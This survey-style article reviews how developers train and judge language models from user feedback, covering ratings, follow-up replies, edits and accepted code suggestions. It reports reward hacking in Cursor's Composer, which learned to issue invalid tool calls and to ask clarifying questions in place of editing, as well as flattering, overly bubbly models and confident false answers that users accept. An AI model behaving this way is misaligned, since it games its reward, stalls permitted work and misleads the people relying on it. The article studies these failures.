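A more basic problem with user feedback is that most users don't give any. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) write in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* that only 1–3% of users press buttons such as thumbs up or thumbs down. They cite *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which gives the same range but did not measure it. The nearest citation in *DRIFT* is to a May 2024 guide on the website of Nebuly, a company that helps businesses collect feedback on their language models and so has a commercial interest in the idea that buttons aren't enough. A notice for a Nebuly talk in February 2025, AI Accelerator Institute's *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly*, gives a figure of less than 1%.

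Published logs also show low rates, but in different units. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, these developers pressed a thumbs button on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Those turns came from about 120 conversations, 2% of the total, so the share of developers who ever pressed a button could be much higher, up to almost a third. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) gives a rate of under 2% of reports for Asta, a set of AI tools for researchers. At Meta, where users have to hold a finger on a message to react, Han and colleagues found hearts on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages.

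Low response rates would matter less if the people who responded were typical. Suppose users are satisfied with 700 of 1,000 answers and rate 7% of those, but are 2.5 times as likely to rate an answer that dissatisfies them. The developer would receive about 49 thumbs up and 53 thumbs down, and might conclude that only 48% of answers were good. Those response rates are the default assumptions in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), not direct measurements.

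The developer can't work out the response rates from the buttons alone. If there are twice as many thumbs down as thumbs up, the same paper calculates that dissatisfied users could be 0.9 times as likely to respond as satisfied users if 30% of answers are good, or 4.7 times as likely if 70% are. To narrow that range, the developer needs separate evidence of quality, such as a survey of a random sample of users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses thumbs data from Anthropic's Claude, warns that very helpful conversations may be over-represented as well as very problematic ones.

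Selection also affects what a model learns. Han and colleagues class heart reactions as implicit feedback, but people give them on purpose, so they are explicit in the sense used here. Hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to say goodbye. The team trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart, counting no reaction as no heart. If people react to one message in 1,000, each message carries at most about 0.011 bits of information, but Meta has enough users to build a dataset of a million examples.

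The reward model's average score predicted users' behaviour well, with a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot. When the team used the model in training alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but it also became more bubbly and its helpfulness score fell. Taken too far, this kind of training led models to end messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This resembled, in milder form, the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025. Giving hearts a third as much weight still raised their rate by 9.7%, with only a small loss of helpfulness.

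## What users say next in a conversation

Few users press a feedback button, but many write another message, which often shows what they thought of the last answer. If an applicant asks for a shorter letter and then writes "No, half a page at most", the new draft was still too long. Researchers can collect such replies from ordinary logs without interrupting users or hiring annotators. It is harder to work out which messages contain a judgement and what a better answer would have been.

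### Five kinds of reply

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) divided the feedback in users' replies into five types. One of the researchers read 300 conversations from a public log and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223 conversations, 77 contained feedback, with 101 pieces in total.

| Type | What the applicant might write | Number found |
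|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Cut the letter to half a page." (after "Make it shorter.") | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Did you keep the part about my apprenticeship?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I worked there for three years, not five." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error only | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Praise | "Great, thank you!" | 9 |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues count every type except praise as negative, though they note that a request for clarification suggests the answer was on the right track. Some messages are hard to classify. For example, an annotator could read the applicant's request for a warmer tone as a correction, or as a new request that implies no criticism of the draft.

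Researchers also disagree on whether to call these replies explicit or implicit. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe them as explicit cues, while Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use the same five types but call them implicit feedback. If feedback is explicit only when the user intends it as feedback, "That's wrong" is explicit and a rephrased request is implicit.

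### From a log to training data

Most of this research uses two public logs, each with about a million conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M covers 25 language models and comes from Chatbot Arena, where people go to test models. WildChat comes from people who received free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. Liu and colleagues consider WildChat closer to everyday use. Its conversations are longer and its tasks more complex, while LMSYS-Chat-1M has more odd and ill-defined requests.

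Don-Yehiya and colleagues turned LMSYS-Chat-1M into training data roughly as follows:

1. They removed conversations in which the user never replied to an answer, which left 334,319.
2. They gave each conversation to Mixtral, an open language model, with definitions of the five types, and asked it to copy out any feedback and name its type.
3. A program checked that the copied words really appeared in one of the user's messages, and discarded the record if they did not.
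4. They attached each label to the answer just before the message.
5. They used the praised answers as demonstrations, and later added criticised answers with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which doesn't need pairs.

Other researchers end by building pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If a user rephrases a request, the second answer can count as preferred to the first, provided it was better. Researchers can also use an answer the user criticised as the rejected one and have a model write the preferred one.

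The definitions in the second step improved Mixtral's results. When the team left them out and asked only for signs of satisfaction, Mixtral copied out 693 passages, none of which matched the feedback the human annotator had found. With the definitions, it copied out 134 passages, of which 58 matched. It still missed over 40% of the annotator's 101 cases, and more than half of the passages it copied out were not feedback by the annotator's standard.

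The method produced 173,859 pieces of feedback when applied to the whole log. If the error rate stayed the same, about 100,000 of them were mistakes, but some of the mistakes are debatable. One user who had asked how a model worked then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this as a request for clarification, but the annotator took it as a new question.

The team then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model not yet trained to chat, on about 8,400 praised answers. GPT-4 rated the new model's answers better than the original's 78% of the time. Training on the same number of random conversations gave 75%, so most of the gain came from training on conversations of any kind. Adding criticised answers to the praised ones raised the figure from 78% to 79%.

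### How well software finds feedback

The labels that Don-Yehiya and colleagues released covered only messages that contained feedback, so they couldn't be used to test how well a program ignores other messages. Liu and colleagues therefore labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. Two of them separately labelled about half of the conversations and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for praise, complaint or neither, and 0.60 for the five types plus "none", so people can do this task fairly consistently.

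GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, often mislabelled users' messages, even with a new prompt that included worked examples. It chose correctly among the six labels for 49% of messages, up from 22% with the earlier prompt. It was right 55% of the time when classifying messages as praise, complaint or neither, and 42% of the time when judging whether a message contained any feedback.

These scores are worse than they look. The paper's averages for the three-way test imply that about three quarters of the messages contained no feedback, so a program that always answered "neither" would have scored about 75%. In the same test, only 30% of the messages that GPT-4o-mini marked as complaints were complaints. The yes-or-no result is odd, because merging categories can only remove errors, which should raise accuracy. Liu and colleagues must have scored the two tests on different messages or in different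 ways.

Estimates of how often users give feedback vary just as widely. In the WildChat conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort WildChat messages. By their figures, about 38% of messages after the first were feedback. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, found that only 18% of follow-up messages openly expressed a view of the answer. All three studies used WildChat, so much of the difference must come from what they counted as feedback.

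Complaints far outnumber praise in these studies. Peng and colleagues found 17% negative and 1% positive. The pattern also holds among professionals. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) studied conversations between senior software engineers and a coding assistant at their company, and classified 20% of the engineers' replies as negative and 3.5% as positive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' explanation is that a correction may get the user a better answer, while thanks will not.

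### When praise and complaints mislead

Liu and colleagues warn developers against using all the praise they find, even though there is so little of it. They compared 1,000 requests that led to praise with 1,000 random ones from each log, and the first group scored slightly higher on an automatic measure of toxicity. They also read some of the conversations and saw users praising models for answering requests that the models should have refused.

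Many of the praised requests in LMSYS-Chat-1M were jailbreak attempts, in which a user tries to get a model to produce content that its developer has forbidden. Some users praised the model to encourage it to go further. A developer who trained on this praise would teach the model to comply with such attempts. The problem varies with the users. On a scale of prompt quality from 0 to 1, praised requests averaged 0.18 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, against 0.31 for random ones, but in WildChat they scored slightly above the random ones.

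Complaints can mislead in the same way, because people also object when a model rightly refuses. Peng and colleagues used a language model to look for such complaints in their data and corrected 572 of about 186,000 labels. They then tested reward models on pairs in which refusing was the right response to a harmful request. The model trained on corrected labels scored the refusal higher in 90% of pairs, compared with 29% for the model trained on uncorrected labels. But the correction also lowered the share of harmless requests on which the reward model scored the helpful answer higher, from 97% to 72%.

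The Qwen Team gives each reply two separate labels, one for the user's verdict and one for a language model's judgement of whether that verdict was fair. An engineer's complaint about an assistant that had followed instructions correctly would be labelled negative and unfair. This method records what the user felt, but it also lets the model's judgement override the user's.

### What happens when models learn from complaints

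Liu and colleagues expected the content of a complaint to be more useful than just knowing that a user had complained. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had led to complaints, either given only the original request or also given the old answer and the complaint. They trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate these answers.

The team tested the results on two benchmarks that a language model grades. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions that people wrote for the purpose, and WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users. These are the scores after training on WildChat, where higher is better:

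| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised answers, with KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that also used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

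Using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench, but on WildBench it did worse than ignoring users' reactions, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Results from training on LMSYS-Chat-1M were similar, except that on MT-Bench the complaints helped Vicuna but not Mistral.

A test with a reward model suggests why. The reward model rated the answer written with the complaint higher than the one written without it 9% of the time when it was given only the original request, and 44% of the time when it was also given the complaint. The new answers met a wish the user had not yet expressed. If the applicant asks for a shorter letter and later for a warmer one, this method teaches the model to respond to "Make it shorter" with a short, warm letter, which the next applicant may not want. Liu and colleagues suggest that this does more harm on WildBench because its requests already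 spell out what the user wants.

But even when the reward model had the complaint in its input, it scored the answers that used the complaint higher only 44% of the time, so guessing ahead can't be the whole explanation.

### DRIFT

*DRIFT*, by Wang and colleagues, built preference pairs from users' complaints without using a stronger model to write the better answers. It used WildFeedback, a set of WildChat conversations in which GPT-4 labelled users' satisfaction. About 12% of the conversations showed dissatisfaction and 5% showed satisfaction.

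They first trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 491 conversations in which a dissatisfied user became satisfied after a revision. Each of these conversations supplies both a rejected answer and a chosen one. For the remaining conversations, they used the answer the user disliked as the rejected one. They then gave the current model the whole conversation, including the complaint, and used its new answer as the chosen one. After training on these pairs with DPO, they had the improved model write new answers and repeated the process.

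The design assumes that the new answer is better. This is plausible when a newer model is given the complaint and rewrites an old ChatGPT answer, but nobody checks each pair. A model trained on these pairs may learn to avoid the old ChatGPT style in general as well as the fault the user complained about.

Wang and colleagues tested the models on WildBench and on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares their answers with those of a reference model. The AlpacaEval scores here are corrected for length, because language-model judges tend to favour long answers.

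| Stage | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7 | 55.1 | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| After the 491 real pairs | 49.1 | 54.9 | 42.1% | 45.8% |
| After DRIFT, better of two rounds | 51.7 | 58.3 | 42.7% | 47.5% |

The gains on WildBench came almost entirely from DRIFT. On AlpacaEval 2, more than half of the length-corrected gain came from the 491 real pairs. Without the length correction, the win rates rose by 9 and 12 points, so longer answers account for much of that increase.

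### Why the results differ

One reason is that older GPT models wrote the answers in WildChat, so training a better, current model to imitate even the praised answers can make it worse. Wang and colleagues tested a rival method that uses praised answers as the chosen answer in each pair. After two rounds, the smaller model's WildBench score had fallen from 48.7 to 37.9. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in WildFeedback, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 37.9% to 18.9%.

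Their own method raised the score to 46.1% with the same conversations. It doesn't treat any answer as good. Instead, it compares how probable the model finds each token of the old answer (a word or part of a word) with and without the user's next message in view:

signal for a token = log P(token, given the request and the reply) − log P(token, given the request)

Suppose an assistant opens a work email with "Hey" and the user replies, "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone." If the model gave "Hey" a probability of 20% before seeing the reply and 2% after, the signal is log(0.02/0.20), or about −2.3, and training makes "Hey" less likely. An unrelated reply, such as an arithmetic question, hardly changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it, and messages don't need to be labelled as feedback. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on random rather than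 selected WildChat conversations, it still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 0.6 on a test of mathematics and coding. They acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a fair request from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

Filtering the training data makes an even bigger difference. Jin and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model rewrite answers in response to users' complaints, then trained it on the resulting pairs. In their main test, a language model judged which answers particular WildChat users would prefer. Training on all the rewrites raised the score by 2.5 points, while using reward models to remove poor rewrites and poor prompts first raised it by 23.4 points. Much of the improvement therefore depended on reward models that had learned from ordinary preference data.

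Jin and colleagues also measured how much the complaint itself helped. After filtering both sets of rewrites, they found that the model trained on rewrites that used the complaint won 52.0% of comparisons with the original ChatGPT answers, while the model trained on rewrites from scratch won 46.3%. On AlpacaEval 2, which isn't about any particular user, the two models scored 35.2% and 34.7% respectively. A complaint may reveal more about what one person likes than about what makes answers better in general, which would help to explain Liu and colleagues' disappointing WildBench results. However, to avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers in the logs with Llama's, so some complaints may concern faults that the new answers didn't have.

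Scoring answers that the model writes during training also helps. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on WildChat replies and used it to rank answers from Llama 3.1. Llama's average score across six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to only 58.6 when it wrote all the answers before training, but to 62.6 when it wrote new ones throughout training. A reward model trained on conventional preference pairs gave 60.4 in the same set-up.

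Finally, some users give better feedback than others. The Qwen Team's engineers knew what they wanted and could usually tell whether they had got it. A model trained to imitate all the assistant's logged work fixed 54.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on bugs in real software. A model trained with a version of KTO that also used the positive and negative labels fixed 59.8%. Leaving out the criticised work produced a worse model than imitating everything, perhaps because a long piece of work that fails at one point still contains many good steps.

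Companies also use replies to judge live products. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* reports that dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% with an update to the company's coding model, and the AI's edits remained in the code slightly more often. Cursor warns that a model trained this way will exploit any weakness in how the company collects and scores signals. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained language models on real logs to simulate the user and rate each answer from the user's point of view. These ratings can reflect only what the logs reveal about real users. Using them as rewards worked as well as using a separate judge model and cut the computation needed for training by more than half.

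### What replies leave out

Many conversations have no user reply to analyse. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, about two thirds ended after one answer. Some of those users had what they needed, and others gave up or went to another tool, but their logs look the same. If an applicant asks for a letter and closes the window after one draft, a developer can't tell whether they sent it or wrote their own.

When people do continue, a new question may mean that they were happy with the last answer. The Qwen Team, for example, treats it as a sign of approval when a user accepts a result and immediately adds a requirement. Peng and colleagues count relevant follow-up questions as mildly positive because they show that the user is engaged. Don-Yehiya and colleagues would class some of the same questions as requests for clarification, which they count as negative. "Did you keep the part about my apprenticeship?"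 could therefore count for or against the previous answer in training, depending on whose labels the developer used.

Users also can't complain about errors they don't notice. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 WildChat interactions and found that in 79% of AI failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. When they replaced the old answers with answers from three current models, failures became much rarer, but the vast majority were still invisible.

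In one common pattern, the AI states something false with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), using Potts and Sudhof's categories, calls this the confidence trap. For example, if an assistant adds a qualification that the applicant doesn't have, and the applicant misses it, the log may well end with "Great, thank you!"

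## Edits and accepted or rejected suggestions

Users may rewrite a draft before using it without ever commenting on it. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) cite logs from about 1,000 Google developers who asked an assistant to change their code. After accepting a change, the developers edited the code by hand 62% of the time and sent the assistant another request only 12% of the time, so a study of their messages alone would miss most of what they did next.

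An edit also contains more information than most comments. A developer who reads "too stiff" learns that something is wrong with a cover letter, while an edit shows which sentence the applicant objected to and what they would rather send. People may not report their editing accurately when asked. Half of the software developers surveyed for *Evolving with AI* (2026) thought AI tools had not changed how often they edited their code. In the study's usage logs, however, AI users' deletions rose by about 102 a month, compared with about 8 a month for non-users. Deletions are a rough measure of editing, since people who insert more code also have more to delete.

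What an edit lacks is a reason, so a developer has to assume one before training on it.

### One edit, three kinds of training data

Suppose the assistant writes "I am a highly motivated team player" and the applicant changes it to "I am a qualified forklift driver". Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to train on such a record:

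- **As a demonstration.** The model learns to imitate the edited letter.
- **As a preference pair.** The edited letter is the preferred answer to the applicant's request and the original is the rejected one, so a developer can use DPO.
- **As a cost.** The developer counts the changes, trains a second model to predict that count, and uses reinforcement learning to favour letters that need few changes.

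The usual count is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Here the applicant replaced three words and deleted one, so the distance is 4. Dividing by the seven words of the original sentence gives 0.57.

When an applicant changes one sentence of a model-written letter, the preference pair normally contains both full versions. In DPO, the text before the edit cancels out because it is the same in both. The words after the edit are also the same, but their probabilities can differ slightly because they follow different text. Training on the pair therefore acts mainly on the changed sentence, whereas imitating the edited letter trains the model on every word, including sentences the applicant may never have read closely.

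In ordinary RLHF the model writes both answers in a pair, but in edit data a user writes one by editing the other. Misra and colleagues show that such pairs still follow the Bradley-Terry formula if users edit in a balanced way. For example, if an ideal model would write one answer four times as often as another, users must be four times as likely to change the second into the first as to do the reverse. This is a strong assumption, and it fails when people edit for reasons unrelated to their original request.

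The team tested imitation and DPO with simulated users. The language model Qwen3-32B played the users, editing a smaller Llama model's summaries and emails to fit a hidden list of preferences. A thorough user applied the whole list, and a partial user applied only a few items each time. After training, each model did 200 new tasks for a thorough user. The table gives the average edit distance as a share of the model's text length, so lower is better.

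| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edit pairs, with DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation improved summaries a lot when the training edits were thorough, but hardly at all when they were partial. This makes sense because a model that imitates half-corrected text learns to write that way. DPO only needs the edited version to be better than the original, but DPO on thoroughly edited summaries did worse than no training. The DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the team had to trim the repetition before scoring. Combining imitation and DPO worked best for summaries but not for emails. Misra and colleagues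 did not test the cost method, which they found hard to implement, and left a study with human users to future work.

### When the edited version is not the better answer

Training on edit pairs has the same problem as training on the answers that Liu and colleagues generated from users' complaints, because both treat the new text as the better answer to the *original* request. That is right for the forklift sentence if the letter the applicant pasted in mentioned the qualification. If it didn't, the assistant could not have known about it, and training on the pair would teach the model to invent qualifications.

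A change of goal causes a similar error. If the applicant asks for a letter to a warehouse, then decides to apply to a school and rewrites the opening, the first opening may have been a good answer to the first request. The developer could add the new goal to the request before building the pair, or drop the record, but the log may not show that the goal changed.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often people change their minds. It collected almost 18,000 sessions in which people worked on public software projects with coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own. A language model classified the user as a "mind changer", someone who redirects the goal partway through, in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code and in 8.0% of the others. These labels describe whole sessions, so the share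 of edits that came from a change of mind could be higher or lower.

The more time that passes between the two versions, the weaker the difference is as evidence about the original output. Liang and colleagues built DECODE, a dataset of 53,614 before-and-after pairs from 1,141 developers who had accepted code from an AI completion tool. They followed the code for a median of 50 minutes, but in one case for 283 days. A change within seconds probably corrects the suggestion, while a change after months could reflect anything that has happened to the project since.

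They also used a language model to sort the edits by type. About 56% changed what the code did, 14% improved its quality, 10% adjusted details such as names and values, and 9% removed the AI's code. Changes to what the code did are the hardest to interpret, because the same edit could fix a misunderstanding or start on the next feature. Removals are clearer but less informative. Developers abandoned 31% of completions within 15 minutes, and each of those gives a rejected output with no preferred one to compare it with.

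Current models cannot reliably infer the intention behind a developer's edit. Liang and colleagues gave models such as GPT-5.2 a code completion and the developer's first edit to it, then asked for the final code. The models tended to change too much and often undid the developer's edit.

### CoAuthor and PRELUDE

Two older projects show how HCI and NLP researchers put similar records to different uses. Both relied on models that are now obsolete.

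In *CoAuthor*, Lee, Liang and Yang (2022) aimed to help designers understand what GPT-3 could contribute to writing. They paid 63 crowd workers to write stories and essays in an editor where pressing Tab brought up five suggestions. The editor recorded and time-stamped every insertion, deletion, cursor movement, request, acceptance and dismissal, so other researchers can replay all 1,445 sessions. Writers accepted a suggestion 72.3% of the time and wrote about 73% of the final text themselves. Code completion tools have much lower acceptance rates, but CoAuthor's writers requested each set of suggestions, had five to choose from and were told to collaborate with the system.

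An NLP researcher could turn each acceptance into four preference pairs, each ranking the chosen suggestion above one of the others. Lee and colleagues instead used the logs to study how people and the model worked together, and they warn that counting accepted text or edits is too narrow a measure of a model's usefulness. A writer may use the idea in a suggestion but reject its wording. An applicant might reject a sentence about night shifts and then write a better one on the same subject, and the log would record only the rejection. As a partial test, the team looked for new names in the suggestions that writers accepted. In stories, 13% of these suggestions introduced a new name, and writers used 20% of those names again later.

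Davalos and Zhang (2026) replayed the dataset's sessions in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* and found that 93% of the characters the AI inserted survived in the final text. Writers deleted a smaller share of the AI's characters (7.2%) than of their own (9.6%). In a separate dataset of short programming tasks, 14% of accepted code completions survived intact and programmers discarded 62%. The two survival measures are not equivalent, since changing a few characters is enough to stop a completion from counting as intact, but the number of discarded completions suggests that less of the AI's output survived in the programming tasks.

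Davalos and Zhang suggest that code gets more revision because programmers can run it and see it fail. They also note that the high survival of prose could mean either that writers accepted suggestions uncritically or that they chose short ones with care. Writers paused for a median of 2.8 seconds after accepting a suggestion, about 19 times their usual gap between keystrokes, but this pause is compatible with either explanation.

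PRELUDE came from NLP. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, used edits to infer a written description of what a user wants. Their algorithm, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. It finds the past tasks most similar to the new one and retrieves the preferences it inferred from them.
2. A language model merges these into one description, such as "brief, with bullet points", and the assistant follows it when writing.
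3. The user edits the result.
4. If the edit is small, CIPHER stores the same description with the new task. If it is large, a language model proposes a preference that would explain the edit, and CIPHER stores that instead.

The assistant's weights never change, so the developer doesn't have to train a model for every user, and the safety behaviour it has already tested isn't weakened. Users can also read and correct the description, which they can't do with weights.

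GPT-4 simulated the user in the main experiment, with different hidden preferences for different kinds of document. CIPHER cut the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. But in the version that did best on emails, the inferred description was closest to the correct preference only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. An assistant can therefore greatly reduce editing without correctly identifying the user's preferences, perhaps because a few writing choices, such as keeping emails short, suit several preferences.

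Only three people took part in the evaluation. They edited 20 outputs, and the researchers told them which preference to apply. Misra and colleagues reused these tasks for the experiments in the table above, so the line of work that began with PRELUDE still hasn't been tested with people editing according to their own preferences. DECODE and SWE-chat record people making such edits in real projects, but only to code.

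### Why finished code taught the wrong habits

Developers can also train a model to predict a user's next edit, so that the user doesn't have to ask for it. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes how GitHub built such a feature. GitHub first trained a model on pull requests, the finished sets of changes that programmers submit for colleagues to review. This model tended not to change unfinished code, often suggested nothing, and did worse than a general language model with no special training.

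GitHub says the model did too little because of its pull request data. A pull request shows the final code but not the intermediate edits, their order, or abandoned attempts. Similarly, a developer who collected only the cover letters that applicants sent would never see the sentences they tried and deleted. Pull requests also contain almost no cases in which the right action was to leave the code alone. That gap would seem more likely to make a model do too much, and GitHub doesn't explain how it fits with a model that did too little.

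GitHub then recorded live editing sessions from volunteers on its staff, similar to the keystroke recordings that can serve as demonstrations for teaching models to operate a computer. A model trained on these sessions was GitHub's first to beat the general ones, and a small, carefully chosen set of edits worked better than a larger, less curated one. Because imitation only shows a model what good suggestions look like, GitHub added reinforcement learning, with a large language model as the grader, to teach it what bad ones look like.

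### Cursor Tab and the price of an interruption

Cursor instead used its customers' reactions as the reward. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Unwanted suggestions break programmers' concentration, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

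The post explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance averages −0.15. Showing nothing always gives 0. Because one acceptance offsets three rejections, a model that maximises reward will show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

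A developer can set any other threshold t by rewarding acceptance with 1 − t and rejection with −t. The post describes an earlier version of GitHub Copilot that used a separate small model to score each moment and showed nothing if the score fell below 15%. If that score was a probability of acceptance, as Cursor guesses, the matching rewards would be 0.85 and −0.15. Cursor's real reward is more complicated than the example and also depends on the suggestion's size.

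As in RLHF, training makes high-scoring actions more likely. But the calculation is valid only for actions by the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and watch how people respond. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but rejected fewer. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports an acceptance rate of about 30% for a similar tool from JetBrains. If Tab had started at that rate, 1,000 suggestions from the old model would have led to 300 acceptances and 700 rejections. The new model would have made 790 suggestions, with about 303 acceptances and 487 rejections.

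GitHub's figures follow the same pattern. In tests against the previous version, its May release showed 18.8% fewer suggestions and had a 23.2% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions was unchanged. The November release showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about 4% fewer suggestions. This may still be an improvement for people who dislike interruptions. But some programmers told GitHub that the tool was too eager and others wanted it to make suggestions sooner, so no single threshold can suit both groups.

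### Composer and two ways to avoid a penalty

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle that can produce a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, updates the weights, checks the result on a set of tests and releases it.

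When Cursor gave the old and new versions to different groups of users, the new version's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Shorter waits could explain part of that fall, because the new version also responded 10.3% faster.

Cursor's model, Composer, twice drifted towards actions that avoided a penalty without helping the user, which researchers call reward hacking. The first case involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid tool call, so a failed attempt at a hard task brought a negative reward but an invalid call brought none. As a result, training led Composer to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative.

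In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The applicant would have the same problem if an assistant kept asking about tone and never produced a letter. This is harder to correct than a broken command because some questions are useful. But Cursor's reward function never made asking worse than editing, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Staff noticed this through monitoring and adjusted the reward function until the rate stabilised.

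Tab also receives a reward of zero for doing nothing. This is useful for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion can carry on typing, whereas a person who has asked Composer to do something is still waiting for it.

SpaceX has since renamed Cursor as Grok Build, as Smith (2026) reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*.

### Accepting without checking

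Rewarding a model for accepted suggestions assumes that pressing Tab means approval. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* notes that programmers often accept a suggestion and check it later. If they then delete it, a log that records nothing after the key press still counts the suggestion as a success.

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, measured what students do just after accepting a suggestion. They gave 55 students on a first-year programming course a completion tool that recorded immediate changes separately. On average, a student accepted 17.1 suggestions with the Tab key and left them unchanged, accepted and then modified 17.7, and accepted and then deleted 0.6. Counting only key presses would have given about 35 acceptances per student, but students immediately changed or deleted more than half of these.

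The tool also showed some deliberately wrong suggestions, such as code that made a counter go down when it should go up. Students who accepted more suggestions unchanged also accepted more of the wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.73. Part of this correlation comes from how the measures were defined, because accepting a wrong suggestion with the Tab key raises both. But it would have been much weaker if frequent accepters had checked carefully and rejected the wrong suggestions. Students who spent longer looking at suggestions accepted somewhat fewer wrong ones, but they did no better on the programming task.

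A developer could use code survival as a measure of preference, but people can also keep code they haven't examined. In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit, a saved version of the project. The figure was 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and 55.9% when people and agents wrote it together. Baumann and colleagues say the agent's code could have suited vibe coders better, or they could have looked at it less closely. They also found about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per committed line in vibe-coded work as in jointly written work. The projects may have differed in other ways, but this makes it risky to treat survival as a sign of quality, because a model rewarded whenever its code survived would be rewarded partly for code that nobody had read.

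### When agents work for hours

Composer's users usually react within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects that to change as agents take on longer tasks in the background and people check on them only every few hours. It predicts that feedback on these tasks will be less frequent but "crisper", because people will judge a complete result rather than a single edit. So far, only about one in 1,000 turns in SWE-chat lasts close to an hour or more.

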